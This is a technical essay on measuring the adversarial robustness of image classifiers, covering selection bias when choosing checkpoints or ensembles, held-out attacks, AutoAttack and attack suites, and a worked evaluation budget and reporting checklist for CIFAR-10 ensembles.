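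The distortion is much larger when only one of the two methods being compared benefits from selection. The 43.4% error reported for TRADES came from the checkpoint that did best on the test set, and it looked like a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES, its error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training. Plain adversarial training reached 43.2% when its checkpoint was picked the same way.

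Both sources of inflation affected GAIRAT's published results. Its developers chose among the checkpoints from epochs 59 to 100 by their accuracy under 20-step PGD on test data, because a stronger attack with 200 steps per image took too much computation to run on all of them. The best GAIRAT checkpoint came at epoch 90 or 92, compared with 60 or 61 for plain adversarial training. Since PGD overstated a GAIRAT network's accuracy by almost ten points, the search may partly have favoured checkpoints on which PGD worked badly. Testing this would require running the rescaled attack on all 42 checkpoints.

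Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy under PGD is still normal. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) chooses them this way on validation images, then tests the finished networks with APGD-CE and AutoAttack. The final test can show that a chosen checkpoint's PGD accuracy was inflated, but it can't recover a better checkpoint that was discarded for its lower PGD accuracy.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared nine settings of an attack that changes only a few pixels, using 500 ImageNet images and two networks. On those images, the best setting lowered the two networks' accuracy by 3.2 and 1.8 points more than the untuned attack did. On new images, the gains were 2.3 and 2.8 points, so the average gain hardly changed. On three networks not used in the comparison, the gains were only 1.6, 1.5 and 0.9 points. The evidence is thin with so few networks, but the best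 setting's advantage seems to have carried over to new images better than to new networks.

No study seems to have measured selection bias for ensembles chosen from an adversarially trained pool. Image-by-image results for the 35 trios would be enough to estimate the part caused by sampling, by picking the best trio on a random half of the images, scoring it on the other half, and repeating this over many random splits. Measuring the part caused by the attack gap would require stronger attacks on all 35 trios, including those the first attack ranked low.

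## Testing a selected ensemble on attacks that played no part in the selection

Few developers have the compute to run strong attacks on every candidate, but most can run them on one. A developer who has picked an ensemble with a fast attack can therefore still measure its robustness fairly, provided the final test uses images and attacks that had no influence on the choice.

### The validation procedure

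1. Before running anything, fix the pool, the aggregation rule, the perturbation set and the list of attacks, and split the images into three sets.
2. Score every candidate on the first set with a fast attack and keep a handful.
3. Attack those few as whole ensembles on the second set and pick one.
4. Attack that one on the third set with the held-out attacks, including one designed for its aggregation rule. Run the same kinds of attack on the best single network for comparison.
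5. Report the result, whatever it is.

The images need to be split between selection and testing because each choice favours candidates that happened to do well on the images used to make it, and testing on new images removes that advantage. The images must also be new to the networks, which leaves only the 10,000 test images for public CIFAR-10 networks. Some developers have already used those to choose checkpoints, as with TRADES, and only newly collected images would avoid that problem completely.

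Testing on new images doesn't reduce the attack gap. In the earlier example, candidate B was chosen over a more robust candidate because the selection attack overstated B's 50% accuracy by 12 points. Testing B on new images with the same attack will give about 62% again. A held-out attack with a gap of two points would give 52%. This corrects the estimate but doesn't restore the better candidate to the ensemble, so the attack in the second step still has to be reasonably good.

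The final test needs an attack fitted to the aggregation rule, because an attack that works on every member can still fail on the combination. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) shows that even a simple addition to a network can make a standard attack much weaker than a fitted one. The study compared AutoAttack with attacks that a program assembled for each defence. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 60.04% under AutoAttack and 60.01% under the assembled attack. Adding a random rotation of the input, with the network's weights unchanged, widened the gap from 0.03 to 7.5 points, with accuracy at 49.53% under AutoAttack and 41.99% under the assembled attack.

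### When a held-out attack stops being held out

Suppose a developer runs the final test on the winner, dislikes the result, and tries the other four trios on the shortlist. Assume that all five are equally robust, that the final attack's gap varies between them with a standard deviation of one point, and that each result has an independent sampling error of 0.69 points (5,000 images at 60% accuracy). If the gaps are also independent, the best of the five results will be about 1.4 points above their average. The developer has now used the final attack for selection, and the trio that passes is likely to be one on which that attack works poorly.

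A held-out attack also becomes part of the selection, though less visibly, if the developer responds to a bad result by changing the pool or the aggregation rule and then repeats the test. A fair test of the revised ensemble needs new images and a new attack. New images are easier to find, because there are only a limited number of kinds of attack.

AutoAttack is no longer fully held out, because developers have used it to evaluate their networks since 2020 and the RobustBench leaderboard ranks by it. With the MeanSparse modification, the leading CIFAR-10 network looked more robust under AutoAttack but less robust under an attack designed for MeanSparse.

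Attacks can be added after the final run, and even tuned on the final images. Every adversarial input that a new attack finds is a real error, so the measured accuracy can only move closer to the true worst-case accuracy. Leaving out an attack because it worked, or going back to choose a different ensemble, spoils the test.

### What makes an attack different enough

If an ensemble was selected using PGD, attacking it with another version of PGD that has the same loss is a weak test. Xie and colleagues ran plain PGD and APGD, its self-adjusting form, on ten leading CIFAR-10 defences. With the cross-entropy loss, accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 0.4 points. Switching plain PGD from cross-entropy to their probability-based loss lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 5.5 points.

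Changing the attack's loss matters because the gradient of a loss can point the wrong way. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-dimensional example. An input at 0 may move by up to 2 in either direction, and the attack tries to increase a wrong class's score minus the true class's score. Moving right lowers the true class's score steeply, so the gradient of the difference points right. But the wrong class's score also falls, and the input is still classified correctly at 2. Moving left would have raised the wrong class's score enough to cause a misclassification.

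Their attack avoids this by following only one of the two scores for the first steps, then switching to the difference. Against six of 17 defences based on adversarial training, it lowered accuracy by over two points more than the best single attack previously tried. The paper identifies label smoothing, which trains a network on less confident labels, as a major cause of the problem, and warns that the usual checks for gradient masking miss it. Yao and colleagues suggest that a network adversarially trained on cross-entropy attacks may also become resilient to that loss in particular.

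Targeted attacks also strengthen the test. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class and tends to move towards whichever appears easiest to reach at the start, while a targeted attack pushes towards one chosen class at a time. When Croce and Hein compared the two with nearly the same loss, nine targeted runs beat five untargeted restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 points.

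An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, such as FAB, can break images that other attacks miss. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 33.61% under the targeted attack, 31.19% under FAB and 29.35% under the full suite, so the attacks succeeded on partly different images. But FAB broke no images on a network that keeps only its largest activations, while Square Attack reduced that network's accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. FAB is also unsuitable for a randomised ensemble, because its adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that the ensemble may well classify them correctly on another random draw.

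In the 2020 study, Square Attack, which needs no gradients, was the strongest single attack or tied for strongest on all nine MNIST networks, but it was among the weakest on most CIFAR-10 networks.

Inputs transferred from other models don't depend on the target's gradients either. They should come from models outside the pool, because the selection may already have used attacks on the pool's own members to rank the candidates. Transferred inputs are weak attacks on their own. Liu and colleagues used AutoAttack to make adversarial images for two CIFAR-10 defences and tested a third on them. Its accuracy was 76.13% on one set and 83.58% on the other, compared with 59.53% when they attacked it directly with AutoAttack. Transferred inputs are therefore mainly useful for detecting when a direct attack has failed badly.

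### How much strong attacks still disagree

The 2020 AutoAttack study reported lower accuracy than originally published for nearly all its deterministic models. It also included nine evaluations of classifiers with random components. Accuracy was lower than published in all nine, and by more than ten points in seven of them.

Among the deterministic models, the drops varied widely. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 fell at most 4.6 points below their published figures. Five other networks at the same perturbation size, also trained on some form of adversarial input, fell between 23 and 40 points, so a pool of adversarially trained models can include some whose published figures are far too high. These five came from four methods that change how training generates or labels adversarial inputs, and Ma and colleagues found highly imbalanced gradients in all four.

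The 2021 study by Yao and colleagues set a higher bar by starting from AutoAttack instead of the original papers' attacks. Their program searches over three things: the attack and its settings, the loss, and changes that make the network easier to attack, such as removing a layer or replacing its gradient with an approximation. It works as follows:

1. Try each possible change to the network with a standard attack and keep the best.
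2. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images, and repeat until one attack remains.
4. Remove the images that this attack breaks, and search for the next attack on the rest.

The search, which by default builds a sequence of three attacks, found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial inputs than AutoAttack on ten of 24 defences. The difference was largest on a defence with a detector that refuses to classify suspicious inputs. That defence's robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under three assembled attacks, and 26.87% under eight. On the five leading adversarially trained networks in the study, the search and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.08 points.

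Computing time can matter as much as the choice of attack. On an adversarially trained network that keeps only its largest activations, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 64.91% at a perturbation size of 4/255. The search lowered this by only 1.35 points with its normal limit of three seconds per image and attack, but with a limit of 30 seconds it lowered accuracy to 17.70%.

In 2024, Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks and compared the combination with AutoAttack on the top ten CIFAR-10 defences. The results differed by 0.07 to 0.99 points. The difference was largest for the only ensemble in the group, the adaptive-smoothing entry from the leaderboard. Among the nine single networks, the largest difference was 0.18.

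That ensemble illustrates the problem a selection algorithm would face. It came first of the ten under PGD with cross-entropy, with 74.96% accuracy, but third under AutoAttack, with 68.06%, and fifth under all 17 attacks, with 67.07%. Its accuracy fell by 6.9 points from PGD to AutoAttack, while the single networks lost between 2.2 and 3.0. One ensemble is weak evidence about ensembles in general, but the larger drop is what one would expect if combining networks makes them harder to attack without making them correspondingly more robust.

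| Comparison | Defences | Further drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack against the original papers | Ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks of 2020 | Up to 4.6 points |
| AutoAttack against the original papers | Five networks with unusual adversarial training | 23 to 40 points |
| Yao and colleagues' search against AutoAttack | Five leading adversarially trained networks | Up to 0.08 points |
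| Yao and colleagues' search against AutoAttack | Ten of the other 19 defences | 3 to 51 points |
| 17 attacks against AutoAttack | Nine leading single networks | 0.07 to 0.18 points |
| 17 attacks against AutoAttack | One leading ensemble | 0.99 points |

The figures vary partly because they start from different baseline attacks. The 2020 figures measure how weak the attacks in the original papers were, and the later ones measure what AutoAttack misses. Most of the remaining variation comes from the type of defence. Conventional adversarial training changes a network's weights but leaves it an ordinary differentiable function, so gradient attacks work well and already come close to the best result of any known attack. Detectors, random transformations and unusual layers interfere with the attack, which has to be adapted to each of them differently.

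The leaderboard also includes only defences that standard attacks can handle. This excludes ensembles that vote or pick a member at random, so the small differences between its top entries are a poor guide to such ensembles. The 2024 comparison cannot rule out gradient masking, because all 17 of its attacks use gradients.

### Attack suites that are themselves selected

Choosing attacks for a test suite is much like choosing members for an ensemble, because in both cases each choice should succeed where others fail. Attacks chosen for their results on a few models may be less effective against other models.

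AutoAE, Liu and colleagues' method, repeatedly adds the attack $a$ and number of steps $t$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{S(E\cup\{(a,t)\})-S(E)}{t}$$

where $S(E)$ is the share of images that at least one attack in the suite $E$ breaks. Suppose that attack X breaks 40 of 100 images in 100 steps, Y breaks 45 in 200 steps, and Z breaks 10 in 50 steps. X comes first, with 0.4 images per step. If Y shares 38 of its images with X and Z shares none, Y would now add 7 images in 200 steps and Z would add 10 in 50. The method therefore adds Z next, although Z is by far the weakest attack on its own.

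As the suite grows, the number of new successes an attack would add never increases, so the greedy rule is guaranteed to reach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same number of steps. Voting ensembles have no such guarantee, because a member that adds nothing now can improve the vote once another joins. The guarantee covers only the model and images used to build the suite.

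To test whether an attack suite works on models that weren't used to build it, Liu and colleagues built one suite for perturbations limited per pixel and another for perturbations limited by Euclidean distance. They used 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two older adversarially trained models, ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. They then ran both suites unchanged on 45 leading defences. The suites did at least as well as existing ones in all but one case, and gave the lowest accuracy then known in 29 cases. The gains were small, with the suite beating AutoAttack by 0.01 to 0.46 points on the 20 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

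One result in the paper is hard to believe. A suite built specifically for the leading CIFAR-10 network cut its accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under the general suite. Xie and colleagues' 17 attacks left 66.52% on what appears to be the same network. The special suite consists of four familiar attacks, closely related to those that left accuracy at about 66.5%, so there is little reason to expect a further drop of 20 points. The figure could be a misprint, or some perturbations may have exceeded the limit. Checking the size of every perturbation would settle it. If the figure is right, AutoAttack misses far more adversarial examples on conventional networks than all the other evidence suggests.

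A related method chains attacks so that each starts from the previous one's result. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a genetic algorithm to search for good chains. On CIFAR-10, they used 4,000 training images for the search and all 10,000 test images for the evaluation. Chaining can let changes accumulate beyond the limit, as they did over several rounds because of the bug in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. Mao and Chen's method checks the accumulated change between attacks and shrinks it if necessary.

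In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested generalisation more directly. They used 17 defences to build attack suites and 13 others to test them. Their greedy rule also divides the gain by the added computation, but they targeted the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. A suite scores 100% if its curve matches the one obtained by running every attack in the pool to its limit. They recorded the suites at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass.

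The average scores on the 17 building models and the 13 test models differed by less than 0.4 percentage points at every size. This is good evidence that such suites also work on models that weren't used to build them. The test was fairly easy, though, because nine of the 13 test models come from the same paper or code library as one of the 17, and the attack pool was the same throughout. The pool contained only gradient attacks, so the authors caution that it doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients.

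AutoAttack is still slightly stronger for measuring worst-case accuracy at one fixed pixel limit. At the leaderboard's perturbation sizes, the 12,000-query suite matched or beat it on five of the 13 test models but was 0.2 points weaker on average. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, at most 6,691 per image on these models. The new suites are more useful when the perturbation size is uncertain, because their advantage was measured over the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

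The study also suggests a way to save computation when testing a shortlist. More queries can only lower a candidate's measured accuracy, so if one candidate scores 55% after 4,000 queries and a rival still has 58% after 12,000, the developer can drop the first without finishing its test.

### What each part of AutoAttack costs

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, switched on AutoAttack's four parts one after another and recorded the queries. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The table shows an adversarially trained WideResNet and a sparse network that relies on obscured gradients, with success rates converted to accuracy:

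| Parts run | Queries per image, WideResNet | Accuracy, WideResNet | Accuracy, sparse network |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 196 | 71.4% | 35.7% |
| and targeted APGD | 1,440 | 67.8% | 24.4% |
| and FAB | 3,290 | 67.8% | 24.4% |
| and Square Attack | 6,683 | 67.8% | 13.5% |

On the WideResNet, the last two parts used 78% of the queries and broke no further images. Two other adversarially trained networks gave nearly the same result. On the sparse network, however, Square Attack lowered accuracy by another 10.9 points. Melis and colleagues question whether the last two parts are worth the extra queries for standard robust models.

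Leaving out the slow parts of the attack is reasonable for single conventional networks, and the time savings can be larger still. Xie and colleagues' own attack, followed by a targeted APGD attack, gave lower accuracies than AutoAttack on all 29 networks they tested, in a quarter of the time. But a selected ensemble may not behave like a conventional network, because selection favours candidates that are hard to attack for any reason. It therefore makes sense to leave out the slow parts while comparing many candidates and include them in the final test.

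### A worked budget for seven models

A pool of seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks gives 35 possible trios for a three-member majority vote. The 10,000 test images can be split into sets of 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000. The last set is the largest because it is used to calculate the published figure, while the first is only needed to get a good trio onto the shortlist.

Selection uses 2,000 images. APGD-CE attacks each image once through each of the seven networks, producing 14,000 altered images. All seven networks then classify every altered image, and a trio earns a point for an original image only if its vote is right on all seven altered versions. At about 200 passes per attack, the attacks take 2.8 million passes. The five highest-scoring trios advance to the next stage. In Devvrit and colleagues' three runs, the best trio was always among the top three, so keeping five leaves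 some margin.

The developer next runs the attack on the weakest correct member against each of the five shortlisted trios, using 3,000 images. Each attack has 100 steps, and each step takes a forward pass through three networks and a backward pass through one, so the 15,000 attacks take at most 6 million passes. The developer then chooses the trio with the highest accuracy. If a paired test can't separate the top two, the developer can still take the higher one, because confusing two nearly equal trios does little harm.

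**Final test, 5,000 images.** One trio remains, and each image undergoes up to eight attacks:

- the cross-entropy attack from the first stage, now aimed at the vote, for comparison
- a targeted attack with another loss
- a search for the smallest perturbation
- a search without gradients
- an input transferred from a network outside the pool
- a joint attack on each of the three pairs of members.

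The pair attacks fit the aggregation rule most directly, because a vote of three fails when at least two members are wrong. The gradient-free search needs a score to optimise, which a vote doesn't provide. A natural choice is the median of the three members' margins for the true class, since it is negative exactly when at least two members are wrong.

This makes at most 40,000 attacks. The four AutoAttack-style parts would take about 20,000 passes per image for three networks, or 100 million in total, based on Melis and colleagues' count for a single network. The pair attacks add about 7.5 million and the transferred inputs about 1 million. Testing the best single network with AutoAttack adds 33 million.

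| Stage | Images | Ensembles compared | Attacks on them or their members | Network passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 2,000 | 35 | 14,000 | 2.8 million |
| Shortlist | 3,000 | 5 | 15,000 | 6 million |
| Final test | 5,000 | 1 | up to 40,000 | about 109 million |

The plan takes about 150 million passes, including those for the single network. Running the final test on all 35 trios would take 3.8 billion passes, 25 times as many, and would leave no attack held out from the selection.

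The search without gradients accounts for nearly half of the final test, so the developer could first run it on 1,000 of the images. If 600 of those have survived the other attacks and the search breaks none of them, the share of survivors it could break is very likely below 0.5%, and the developer can probably skip it on the remaining 4,000 images. If it breaks more than one or two, the developer should run it on the rest too.

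With 5,000 images and an accuracy near 60%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 points either way. A paired test would detect a two-point lead over the best single network, or 100 images, however often the two disagree in practice. It would detect a half-point lead, or 25 images, only if the trio and the network disagreed on at most 162 images. A test of this size can therefore show whether ensembling was worthwhile, but it can't settle differences as small as those among the top trios of 2020.

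If the trio loses to the single network, the developer should report both results and use the single network. Choosing the better of the two results inflates the single network's figure by about 0.4 points at most if the trio and the single network are equally good and have the same attack gap.

### Warning signs and what to report

Several patterns in the results suggest that the attacks are failing:

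- **A search without gradients breaks images that gradient attacks missed.** This is the clearest sign, as on the sparse network.
- **Transferred inputs do better than direct attacks.** An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.
- **The ensemble loses much more than its rivals when the loss changes.** The adaptive-smoothing ensemble's 6.9 points, against at most 3.0 for single networks, is an example.
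- **Raising only the rival class's score works better than raising its lead over the true class.** Ma and colleagues saw this on the networks with highly imbalanced gradients.
- **Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or time.** The last figure is then just the point at which the attack stopped.
- **A randomised ensemble scores higher than its members' own results allow.** The randomised pair of 2020 did. A majority vote has no such limit, because each of its members may fail under a different perturbation.

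These are reasons to design another attack before publishing, but they don't prove that the ensemble is weak. An ensemble with none of them could still be weak.

A report should give the size of the pool, the number of candidate ensembles, the images used at each stage and the rule used to select the ensemble. It should list every attack with its loss, steps and restarts, and state which attacks influenced the selection. For the selected ensemble, it should give the accuracy under each attack and the combined accuracy, which counts an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds. It should give the same figures for the best single network.

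The report should give the accuracy under the selection attack next to the combined figure, both measured on the same final images. If the trio drops from 61% to 55% while the single network drops from 58% to 56%, the selection attack overstated the trio's accuracy by at least six points, compared with an apparent drop of two for the network, and the trio's lead came from the attack. Publishing the altered images and the results for each image would let others check the perturbation sizes, run paired tests and add new attacks later. The report should also give the number of times the final test was run and the result of every run.
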